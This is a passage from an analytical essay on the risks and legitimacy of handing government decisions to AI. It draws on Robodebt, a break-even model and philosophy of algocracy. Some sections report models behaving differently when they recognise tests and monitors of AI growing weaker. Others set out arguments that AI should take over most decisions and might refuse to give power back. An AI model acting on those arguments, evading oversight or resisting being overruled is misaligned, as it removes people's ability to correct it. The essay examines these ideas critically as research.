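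Protest worked best, though slowly. People began to complain in large numbers at the end of 2016, campaigners collected their stories online, and legal aid lawyers challenged Robodebt in court. In November 2019 the government dropped the method and conceded that one of the debts was unlawful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which discusses automated welfare decisions, argues that civic protest corrects such systems in ways no internal check can. An internal check could have confirmed that every Robodebt demand followed the formula, but it took outsiders to show that the formula was wrong.

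The same paper describes how this signal could fade. Officials tend to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority, so they defend one another. Citizens conclude that complaining is pointless and stop, so officials hear even less about what is going wrong. A fall in complaints could therefore mean either that decisions have improved or that people have given up.

Under delegation to AI, citizens would still have their votes, and they would still have reason to protest when they could feel a harm and trace it to a policy. Delegation would do the most damage to dissent among officials, because fewer of them would know the work well enough to object.

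### Failures that a good first decade could hide

Some failures, such as a drifting goal, develop so slowly that a government could be happy with its AI system for ten years. Suppose the system that runs the imaginary housing subsidy learns each year from the previous year's results, and the average new flat shrinks by 1 per cent a year. An average of 80 square metres would fall to 72 after ten years and 48 after fifty. No single year's change would be worth debating, and people who grew up in the smaller flats might not think of them as small.

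A system can also make mistakes because the world has changed since it was trained. One trained to set mortgage rules on data from twenty years of low interest rates may give poor advice when rates triple, because that data includes few families who couldn't pay. Human regulators make this mistake too, but some will remember the last crisis or have studied an earlier one.

The same can happen when moral views change. In 1950 sex between men was a crime in England. An AI system built to reflect most people's values at the time would have helped the police enforce the law, and it would have worked as designed. Parliament changed the law in 1967, after a long public argument and ten years after an official committee recommended the change. An engineer would find no fault in such a system, so correcting it depends on people deciding that they no longer want what it does.

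When offices share one AI system, a fault in it affects all of them at once. Suppose ten regional benefits offices each use a different system, and each system has a 2 per cent chance of developing a serious fault in any year. On average, 0.2 offices a year are affected. If all ten share one system with the same 2 per cent risk, the average is still 0.2, but any fault affects all ten. With separate systems, an auditor can see that one office refuses twice as many claims as the others, and those offices can lend it staff. When a shared system develops a fault, the auditor has no unaffected office to compare with and no unaffected office can lend staff, so the fault does more harm and lasts longer.

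The bodies that should catch the fault might share it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a hypothetical authority run by an AI far more capable than people. Legal, political and technical checks on an institution normally work independently, so one can catch what another misses. Rost finds that under such an authority they would start to fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to understand what the authority is doing. Ordinary AI could cause a milder version of this problem. If the ministry, the auditor and the court all consult the same model, the court may find a bad argument convincing for the same reason the ministry did.

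### When a new government inherits the system

Whoever controls an AI system could turn it against the public even if the system works as designed. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a case in which a law-abiding government builds an AI system for its administration and a successor that wants to escape legal limits takes it over. To make the AI's decisions open to review, an agency has to turn broad laws into fixed tests that each decision passes or fails. Honest officials use the tests to keep the system within the law, but the successor can use them to find out what it can get away with. It drafts an action against its opponents, checks whether the review flags it, changes the wording and tries again. In an agency run by people, the successor would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist.

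A made-up example shows how Peterson's formula works. Suppose the administration makes 50 kinds of routine decision, and the successor tries 20 versions of an abusive action in each. Each version has a one in 2,000 chance of passing review, weakening a legal limit and surviving long enough to matter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). With 200 kinds of decision, it is 86 per cent. With the original 50 kinds, a rule that allowed only five versions of each action would cut the chance to 12 per cent.

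More uniform tests make blatant abuse easier to detect, but they also make the lessons of one attempt at abuse more useful for the next. In Peterson's model, the gain in detection shrinks as reforms continue, so a package that at first improves oversight can later raise the risk. The danger comes from making the line between acceptable and unacceptable decisions more predictable for insiders, while better records for outside auditors always help. Peterson also finds that a temporary rush to modernise can do lasting damage, because later democratic governments may undo only part of it.

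The paper is a mathematical argument without data on any real government. Peterson accepts that insiders have always learned to exploit written rules, and AI may only let them do it faster and in more places. But the result counts against the common claim that a government can make delegation safe by documenting and standardising everything the AI does. A thoroughly documented system could work well for the ministers who built it but become dangerous after an election.

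### Why good behaviour in tests may not last

Governments could look for problems by testing an AI system before they rely on it and monitoring it afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, warns that this is getting harder. According to its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers still have no sure way to make an AI system do what they want. Some systems have recently done something else, in one case while AISI itself was running a test. A common precaution is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the article, found that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

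AISI was studying agents that carry out long tasks. A system that drafts laws may be easier to monitor, since everyone can read a bill. But a ministry would probably replace its model every year or two, and a monitoring method that caught every problem during the trial might miss problems in the model the ministry uses ten years later.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 per cent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The model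 may only have been more careful, but the tests would then have measured more careful behaviour than the ministry would get.

### A break-even model

Years of real use would avoid some of these problems, but a simple model shows that even a ten-year trial could reveal little about whether delegation is worthwhile. All the model's numbers are invented. The model measures policy quality in units, where zero is the level people would reach without AI.

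- While the AI system works, it adds *g* = 10 units a year.
- Each year there is a chance *p* = 0.02 that it starts to fail.
- During a failure, policy is *L* = 60 units a year below the human level.
- The failure lasts *T* years, until people take back control. They then repair the system and start again.

On average, the system works for 50 years (1/*p*) before it fails, and gains 500 units in that time. If people need five years to take back control, they lose 300 units, leaving an average net gain of 200 per cycle. If they need 20 years, they lose 1,200, leaving an average net loss of 700. Gains and losses balance when *g*/*p* = *LT*, so over the long run delegation produces a net gain only if the recovery time *T* is less than *g*/(*pL*), which is about 8.3 years.

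Robodebt lasted a little over four years, and Horizon's faults went unconfirmed for about twenty. So democracies with their skills intact have sometimes recovered faster than this threshold and sometimes slower, although the threshold comes from invented numbers.

To end a failure, people have to notice it, work out what to do instead, and make the government do it. A loss of civic capacity mainly slows the first step, a loss of official skill mainly slows the second, and a loss of leverage mainly slows the third. Atrophy matters in the model because it lengthens *T*. Suppose recovery takes five years at first, each year of successful delegation makes it slightly longer because people lose practice, and a failure restores their skills. Since the average failure comes after 50 years, delegation does more harm than good if each successful year adds more than about 24 days to the recovery time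 (3.3 years divided by 50). Researchers have not measured the real figure, and their findings on the effects of lost practice are too mixed to support an estimate.

A ten-year trial would not help much. If the yearly risk of failure is 2 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, whether recovery would take five years or twenty. A country would need nearly 150 years without a failure to rule out a yearly risk above 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Fifteen countries could gather that much experience in ten years, but only if their systems failed independently, and systems that all used the same model would not.

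If a failure is permanent, whether delegation is worthwhile in the model depends on how much people care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a discount rate *r*, the total value of delegation is (*g* − *pL*/*r*)/(*r* + *p*), which is positive only if *r* is above *pL*/*g*, which is 12 per cent here. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away counts for about a tenth as much as the same benefit today.

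The British Treasury has long used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for most public projects. At that rate, the early gains from delegation would outweigh the later losses only if permanent failures started less often than about once in 170 years. Even if most failures ended within five years, the losses would outweigh the gains if more than about one in six failures were permanent.

The model also treats gains and losses as interchangeable, which Popper would have rejected. He thought that governments should try to reduce suffering before they try to increase happiness, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. If AI made queues slightly shorter each year but its failures put innocent people in prison, he would presumably have opposed delegation even if recovery were quick. But much of what better policy could do is prevent suffering, for example by reducing hospital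 deaths, and in those cases his principle gives reasons both for and against delegation.

### Changing the assumptions

In the model so far, people govern at a steady level without AI. This is far too optimistic, because human governments start disastrous wars and ignore warnings of famine. Suppose they also have a 2 per cent chance each year of starting an equally severe failure, and take five years to end it. Over a 55-year cycle they lose 300 units, or about 5.5 a year, so delegation only has to do better than that. The longest recovery time at which delegation is still better then rises from 8.3 years to 14.2.

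| Change to the model | Delegation wins if recovery takes less than |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years |
| AI's yearly gain doubles to 20 units | 16.7 years |
| AI fails half as often | 16.7 years |
| Human rule also fails, as described above | 14.2 years |
| Human rule also fails, and AI fails half as often | 28.3 years |
| Every agency shares one system, which doubles the harm of a failure | 4.2 years |

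A supporter of delegation who accepts the assumptions in the fifth row should expect it to do more good than harm even if failures last 20 years. The last row shows how easily that result can reverse. The model shows that anyone who defends delegation by pointing to AI's better decisions also needs a view about how long its failures would last. The assumptions are too uncertain for the model to establish whether the fifth premise is true.

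AI could shorten that time as well. Imagine a 20-year failure in which people take 12 years to notice the problem, three to prepare an alternative and five to get it adopted. A second AI system that read every complaint and court judgment might notice the problem within a year. Recovery would then take nine years, and the average cycle in the original model would improve from −700 to −40. If AI also prepared the alternative within weeks, recovery would take about six years and the average would rise to roughly +140. Such a system might have spotted that Horizon's supposed thefts followed the same pattern in branches across the country, years before the victims found one another.

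This is a good argument against the fourth premise's claim about noticing faults. It depends on the second system not sharing the first one's blind spots, and on monitoring becoming more reliable, but AISI sees it becoming less reliable. The remaining five years have more to do with power than with detecting faults. Australian officials had a written warning before Robodebt began, and Flint's emergency manager knew that the council had voted to change the water supply.

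Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fault. A monitoring system could report that new flats are getting smaller, but someone who values cheap housing may welcome the news. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) distinguishes the ability to detect errors from the right to choose which ones to correct, and argues that people who want AI to govern are too quick to infer "judging better" from "seeing more". It adds that handing government to AI would concentrate the capacity for self-correction in the companies and officials who develop and run the system. The fourth premise is therefore fairly secure for changes in values, unless an AI system could improve its own moral views.

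### Points of no return

Reversibility is how quickly and easily a society could take back the decisions it has delegated, and permanent failure is the extreme case of low reversibility. Lock-in means that an arrangement or a set of values can no longer be changed, which can happen without any law against change. Rost argues that a right to override an AI authority is adequate only if people have the abilities needed to use it. For example, a parliament might have the legal right to switch off the system that calculates pensions, but it couldn't use that right if nobody else could work out what 12 million pensioners are owed next week.

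The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes how societies and other complex systems get into such positions. Some threats weaken the ability to respond to them. Organised criminals, for example, bribe the police and frighten witnesses, which makes the next crime easier. The essay argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst harm, when people still have considerable power but not enough to recover. It is usually impossible to say exactly when a society passes this point. For a parliament that relies on AI, it might be the year when the last officials who could run the pension system without AI retire, even though pensions would keep arriving on time for decades.

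The essay's examples, such as cults and HIV, all involve something harmful from the start. An AI system that governs well weakens people's ability to respond to problems before any appear. This is harder to notice, but it leaves more time to act, since a government could rebuild the lost skills while the system still worked. For example, a country with functioning schools could train new tax lawyers within a decade if it chose to.

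Human rule can lock in errors too. The US constitution gives Wyoming as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. It also forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Human governments also cause harm that no later government can undo, such as the extinction of species. If AI would have prevented some of that harm, refusing its help also has permanent effects.

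Death has limited how long rulers can preserve their values. The dictator Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years and chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime as king. After Franco died in November 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the regime, and Spaniards voted in free elections in June 1977. An AI system's owners could copy it unchanged for centuries, so it would not need a successor who might change course. But software is also easier to alter than a constitution or a generation of judges, for anyone with the authority and skill to do it. A parliament that could still govern without its AI system could quickly replace the system's goals. If it had lost that skill, it would have to ask the system to write its own replacement.

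## What would be lost if AI governed well for ever

If the AI system in the break-even model never failed, delegation would bring a gain every year and the fifth premise would be false. Some people would still object to living under it. We can test whether they have a reason that doesn't depend on risk by imagining a country where an AI ruler makes every law. The ruler makes no mistakes, nobody can tamper with it, and it will serve people well for ever.

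An AI ruler has set the pension age at 67, which is the best age for the country when everyone's interests are properly weighed. A 66-year-old bricklayer with a bad back would like to stop work now. He accepts that the decision is right, but wonders whether he has lost anything by having no say in it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper on who should choose the values of AI systems, distinguishes two kinds of complaint about leaving people out. Instrumental complaints are that it leads to worse results, while non-instrumental complaints are that it wrongs people whatever the results, for example by dominating them. Under the flawless ruler, the bricklayer has only non-instrumental complaints. Mill's case against the good despot was largely instrumental, because he expected a passive people to decline, and this ruler would prevent any decline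 that harmed them.

Even if nobody can build an AI that governs well for ever, it matters whether anything would be wrong with being ruled by one. If not, the case against delegation should weaken as AI becomes more reliable. But greater reliability won't fix a problem that would exist even under an AI that governed well.

### Whether democracy is only a means

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman describes a similar ruler, which he calls an algocrat. It would read everything in digital form and know what citizens wanted, but it would follow its own judgement about justice and the common good, even against citizens' wishes. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40 per cent of Americans, 31 per cent of Britons and over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents. Replacing some politicians is a much smaller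 step than obeying an algocrat, so the survey is weak evidence that people want one.

The algocrat is a problem for the usual defences of democracy. Lechterman argues that if democracy is valuable only because it tends to bring peace, prosperity and respect for rights, we would be morally obliged to hand power to an algocrat that reliably did better. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council*, gives a better defence based on results, arguing that equal votes and accountability make biased decisions less likely. That is a good reason to distrust a council of human experts, or an AI system that might favour its makers. But Vandamme concedes that the argument may not be enough against purely hypothetical rivals, which would include a flawless algocrat.

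Another defence of democracy is that it treats citizens as equals, since giving some people more power suggests that they are wiser or worthier. But an algocrat would leave all citizens equally powerless, and Lechterman points out that it would not live among them or claim privileges. Rost cites a possible reply from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that people must be able to recognise that their institutions treat them as equals. Under an algocrat, the bricklayer may have to take it on trust that a pension age of 67 doesn't favour people who work at desks.

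Lechterman suggests that the remaining loss is alienation. People could not see their society as something they had made, because its laws would not come from them. But one voter among 50 million can hardly see the pension age as something he made either, especially if he voted for the losing side, though he can at least belong to a movement that sometimes wins. Lechterman is unsure how much this sense of having made one's society is worth, and thinks many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. A parent whose child survived because of better hospital policy would probably accept that trade.

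A ruler could also stay closer to the public by working out what people want and doing it. Lechterman discusses a proposal to infer this from their travel, purchases and online searches, and objects that this data may reveal people's vices more than their values. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution*, even a system that correctly identified people's judgements would leave out an essential part of democracy, which is that citizens decide together and answer for what they decide.

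### Good decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher David Estlund has tried to show how seriously rule by the wise challenges democracy, though he does not think the challenge is fatal. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument for epistocracy that Estlund wanted to answer:

1. We should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making partly by standards that don't depend on the procedure, such as whether the outcomes are good.
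2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes meet those standards.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or main authority.
4. It is therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds power.

Estlund rejects the inference that people who know more should therefore have authority over others. Rost reports that he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what you should eat, for example, but that doesn't give her the right to make you eat it. Estlund thinks political arrangements must also be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which means giving people reasons they can understand.

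Danaher applies this to algocracy, in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions or understand them:

1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of a type of Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The method wastes less and works faster, but no worker could find anything without the software. He fears that government could go the same way, one helpful system at a time. He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. If software picks out suspected tax evaders, for instance, people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

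The flawless ruler could be easy to understand, however. Danaher expects real systems to be opaque because companies keep them secret, because the makers of programs that learn from data often can't work out why the programs reached a result, and because teams build new software on top of old. If the ruler answered the bricklayer's questions honestly and clearly for as long as he liked, the bricklayer would understand the pension age better than most voters understand most laws. He would still have taken no part in choosing it, so even a perfect explanation would satisfy only half of Danaher's first premise.

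In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to these duties in the same way as human rulers, so standards designed for human government apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate, though this does not make it legitimate.

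One possible reply is that the duties fall on the people who put the algorithm in charge. According to the MINT research lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. On that view, a parliament that installed a ruler nobody could question would wrong its citizens, even if the ruler itself owed them nothing. It is harder to say who would owe citizens an explanation two centuries later.

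The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that the demand for acceptability would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Some thoughtful people object to majority rule, and few voters can follow a central bank's reasoning. If no government fully meets the standard, AI rule can only meet it to a greater or lesser degree. Danaher warns that blocking algorithms everywhere would give up real benefits, including perhaps fairer treatment of minorities. He thinks that legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. By that standard, the flawless ruler's results could outweigh its defect in procedure.

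### Living at another's discretion

Republicanism, in the philosophers' sense, holds that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Its best-known living defender, Philip Pettit, calls this domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses it against the hope that a superintelligent AI might simply be kind:

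1. To be free, people must not live under a power that can interfere in their choices without their control.
2. A superintelligent AI would have that power, however friendly it was.
3. People living under such an AI would therefore be unfree.

Sparrow compares people who depend on an AI's goodwill to the pets of a kind owner, who run about the house only because the owner allows it. He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI would have reason to flatter it in case its goodwill ended. The bricklayer's AI will always govern well, so for him only the inequality of power remains.

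The hardest case for this objection is an AI ruler that could never want to harm anyone, and Sparrow admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people would still be unfree if the AI were able to harm them, even if it never wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and fixing its aims permanently would make any error in them more dangerous.

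Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could also interfere at will and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who finds that absurd must reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligent AI. The attack goes ahead if humanity's own AI cannot act against humanity's interests, but an AI that can do so stops it. The second outcome is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people.

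This argument is persuasive about atrocities, where other people's lives are at stake, but it would justify only a ruler that steps in to prevent grave wrongs. When the bricklayer's neighbours argued about pensions, they were not about to commit such a wrong. Luck also compares benevolent domination to parenting, but acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

The republican objection depends on whether people can take power back. A flawless system that citizens could dismiss would not dominate them, much as a good doctor doesn't dominate a patient who is free to find another. Rost describes a related view, fiduciary theory, which treats a government like a trustee. It must act in the people's interest and they must be able to end the arrangement, but they need not have chosen the trustee.

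A right to dismiss the system is of little use if nobody could govern without it. For a republican, then, a loss of civic capacity matters even if nothing ever goes wrong. As people forget how to manage without the system, it becomes their master, even if it still governs well and no law has changed. This gives people a reason to keep practising self-government that does not depend on the argument's fifth premise.

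### Achievements that belong to a people

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. He objects instead that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means what a people achieves together, since individuals under an AI ruler could still be brave or generous.

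The British campaign against the slave trade illustrates what might be lost. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade, and in 1807 Parliament banned it. A flawless ruler would have banned the trade on its first day in power, but the British people would have had no part in the decision.

The same example shows the difficulty with Donahue's objection. Between 1792 and 1807 British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery, and no achievement of the British public could have made that delay worthwhile. A people can be prouder of ending a more serious wrong, but its victims also suffer more from the delay. The objection is therefore more convincing where delay does little harm, as when a country decides whether to turn a royal forest into a public park. People might also achieve great things together without making laws, for example by taking in refugees,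 though it is debatable whether that would be enough.

### The case for handing over power

No ruler is flawless, but some people think AI could come close enough. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, from government to the use of resources in space. The essay is a personal guest post by a pseudonymous writer who was visiting the research organisation Forethought.

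It predicts that AIs will become better decision-makers than people for three reasons. Developers can aim to make AI virtuous, whereas people evolved without any such aim. AI could also be far more intelligent than people, and it could act quickly enough when technology is changing too fast for human deliberation. Bentham's Bulldog would already generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

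The essay argues that our society is probably making moral mistakes comparable to those of earlier societies, almost all of which oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners. People also tend to correct the mistakes they are least attached to, so those that remain are probably the ones they most want to keep. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that one example is the neglect of suffering among wild animals and, in future, perhaps among digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own).

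If that is right, keeping people in charge could preserve today's moral mistakes indefinitely, even with excellent AI advice. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Bentham's Bulldog also opposes permanently building today's values into AI, and wants AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their minds. An AI fixed to the English values of 1950, for example, would still condemn sex between men.

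Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. An unguided future, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, or under 1 per cent of the best. Suppose it has exactly 1 per cent, and that handing control to AI leads either to the best future or to one worth nothing. Handing over control is then the better bet if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But if failure would be as bad as the best future is good, the chance must be above 50.5 per cent. The case for handing over control therefore depends heavily on how bad failure could be, and the essay sets six conditions to guard against it.

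| Condition | What the essay asks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, from their behaviour or from inspecting how they work inside | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Philosophical aptitude | Interest in moral truth and skill in finding it, judged by philosophers or benchmarks | Philosophers disagree about the answers |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise values when the evidence changes | Revised values could also be worse |
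| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Somebody must judge which reasons are good |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority before AIs take most decisions | The greater the gap, the less people can check |
| Testing | Success in low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, then a period of deciding jointly with people | Running a company well is weak evidence about governing |

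The condition on philosophical aptitude is probably the hardest to check. Anyone can see that Carlsen has won a chess game, but there is no comparable way to see that an AI is right about a moral question. Philosophers could judge whether its reasoning was careful, but careful reasoning can start from a false premise. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AI itself whether its values are objectively right, once people have good evidence of its philosophical ability, but people would still have to judge that evidence.

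A virtuous AI might also refuse to give power back. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that on an Aristotelian view of virtue, a highly intelligent agent can flourish only with a strong sense of its own identity and dignity, which includes some willingness to resist arbitrary interference. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handover should ideally be reversible by a legal process. But people would be most likely to use that process when the AI was correcting a mistake they cherished, which is when Bentham's Bulldog expects the AI to be right. An AI ruler that followed this reasoning would have a motive to ignore them.

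Companies or governments could also try to build the ruling AI to serve themselves. To prevent this, the essay suggests an international project, or requiring the leading companies' models to agree before they act. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to cheat, but it would help less with mistakes that the models share.

Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the objection that AI government would disenfranchise people. The essay prefers giving AIs political rights, after which they would gradually outvote people. If digital minds come to vastly outnumber people, excluding them would disenfranchise far more beings. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs managed the rest of space. And if it is wrong to take decisions away from people, an AI with better moral judgement would know that and leave them more freedom.

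That last reply applies to the flawless ruler too. If freedom and shared achievement are part of living well, such a ruler would return many decisions to the public, and the bricklayer might get his vote on pensions. Sparrow would answer that a master can withdraw whatever it allows. But a ruler that left most lawmaking to people would have much less control over them, which is part of why it would be much easier to live with.

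The reply about numbers depends on whether AI systems can have experiences or interests, which is highly contested. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could in principle count as a person without being able to feel anything, if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. They don't think today's systems qualify. They also reject giving artificial persons the same rights on the same terms as people, because the two differ too much in their identity, what they need to continue existing and their reasons for cooperating. For example, if AIs could vote, a company might be able to copy one ten million times before an election.

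### Whether a people could choose such rule

Suppose that, after years of honest debate, 60 per cent of a country's voters choose to put the flawless ruler in charge for ever. Losing a vote is normal in a democracy, but the losers can usually try again at the next election. This vote would take that chance away from both sides.

Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". Other irrevocable choices, such as having a child or donating a kidney, close off some options but leave the person to make the rest of their choices. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation, and that obeying a superintelligence would make that authorisation unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified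 to resist its judgement. This could happen even if the constitution allowed people to resist.

Real voters would not know that an AI ruler was flawless. They would have only its record so far and its builders' assurances. At most, they could consent to a very promising system whose future behaviour they could not check.

The choice looks even weaker for people born later. If ages are again evenly spread, half the adults 25 years after the referendum will have been too young to vote in it, so only 30 per cent will have voted for the ruler (0.6 × 0.5), and after 50 years none will have. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

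But no living American voted for the US constitution, and few people think this alone makes it invalid. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legitimacy does not require consent. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The flawless ruler could pass that test for people not yet born. Raz limits the account to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves, though, and people who grew up under the ruler would know other kinds of government only from history.

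Refusing AI rule also binds people who have no vote, since they inherit any wars, debts and extinctions that human governments go on to cause. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have locked in harmful institutions too, and sees no obvious reason to think human power that may later pass to AI is safer than AI power that may later pass to people. One reason to think it is safer is that only refusal leaves the choice open, since a country that turns down permanent AI rule in 2050 can still accept it in 2070. That favours waiting, unless the delay itself causes permanent harm.

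Having the AI's mandate expire every 19 years unless voters renewed it would address much of this concern, because almost everyone would get to vote on it at some point. But voters would have a real choice only if enough people could still run the country without the AI.

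## Ways of using AI that keep people practised in governing

The argument against delegation fails if any one of its premises is false. A country could make the second premise false by finding arrangements that keep most of the gain in policy quality but leave people enough practice. It could make the third false by preserving skill and leverage in some other way, or the fifth by making failures so short that they no longer outweigh the gain. Some proposals restrict what AI may do, while others give people more to do, occasionally with AI's help.

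### Dividing the work

Legislators could use AI to inform their choices but make those choices themselves. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes this distinction in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). In his view, AI may help a legislature acquire, organise, analyse, compare and communicate knowledge, but the legislature itself should decide the law's future direction, balance competing interests, justify its choice in public and take responsibility for it.

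One of Zamboni's reasons is that laws create something new, while AI's knowledge comes from the past. This argument is not very convincing, because human lawyers also learn from the past and a model can suggest a rule that no parliament has tried. The point about responsibility is stronger, since it would hold no matter how capable AI became.

Under Zamboni's division, an AI system could tell members that a fixed payment per home would produce more homes, but mostly small flats. Members would then have to decide whether they wanted that. They would keep practising judgement however good the analysis became, so part of the second premise would not hold. Nobody has yet tested whether a legislature can keep to this division, and it could fail in two ways. If the system narrows four hundred options to four, it makes most of the choice before members see them. Many interns also learn to judge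 by gathering knowledge, so a parliament that gave that work to AI could respect the division perfectly and still run short of people with good judgement.

Bresciani (2025) argues that AI's contributions to parliament are constitutionally acceptable as long as they remain open to public debate. Human experts can also be opaque and biased, and AI might let more people join technical debates by making specialist knowledge easier to get. But if nobody is left who can dispute AI's contributions, they are open to debate only in a formal sense.

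Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for a model in the US law that controls government agencies. Legislatures and courts usually know less than the agencies they oversee, and an agency may drift away from its purpose. US law manages this partly through procedure, so judges don't have to become experts in every field. The paper is about decisions on how to govern AI, but a parliament would face the same problem with any capable AI system.

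| What US law asks of agencies | Caputo's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Follow an "intelligible principle" set by Congress, which must be very explicit about major questions | Delegate only for specific, limited purposes |
| Leave some powers with Congress | Have people make or closely direct certain decisions, such as those on autonomous AI in the military |
| Give the true reasons for a decision and consider all the evidence | Require reasons from the AI system, and check them by inspecting how it works |
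| Notify the public of a planned rule and consider comments | Require the system to take public input into account and respond to it |

For the housing subsidy, parliament would tell the system to house families on the waiting list as soon as possible and bar it from redefining "family". The system would publish a draft with reasons, and would have to answer a mother who objected that the flats had one bedroom. An official would then accept or reject the draft. If objections sometimes changed the result, people would have a real say in Pateman's sense. They would also have a good chance of noticing a drift in the system's goal within the first year of that drift, which bears on the fifth premise.

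Agencies have worked under such rules for decades, so there is better evidence for them than for most proposals in this field. But that history also shows how the rules can weaken. After striking down two major delegations in 1935, the Supreme Court accepted nearly every one it reviewed for the next ninety years, so the "intelligible principle" requirement came to exclude very little. The requirement to give true reasons is also harder to enforce against AI. A court can question an agency's staff and read their emails, but a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Caputo hopes that inspecting models will eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about a human official's motives, and calls the analysis preliminary.

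### Legal limits in California, the UAE and the European Parliament

Lawmakers in several places are trying to write the line between help and replacement into binding rules.

| | Status | Main limit on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Constitutional amendment planned for introduction on 7 December 2026 | It must not replace human decision-making in lawmaking | How to establish what AI's role was |
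| United Arab Emirates | Decree-law reported on 8 December 2026, with detailed rules to follow | It must not exercise the discretionary powers of federal authorities | How closely people must oversee each use |
| European Parliament | Guidelines still in preparation in early November 2026 | Members must check their work and be open about using AI | Whether the rules will bind members |

The California proposal comes from Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, who told NPR that "AI is not the 4th branch of government." A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it, but legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters.

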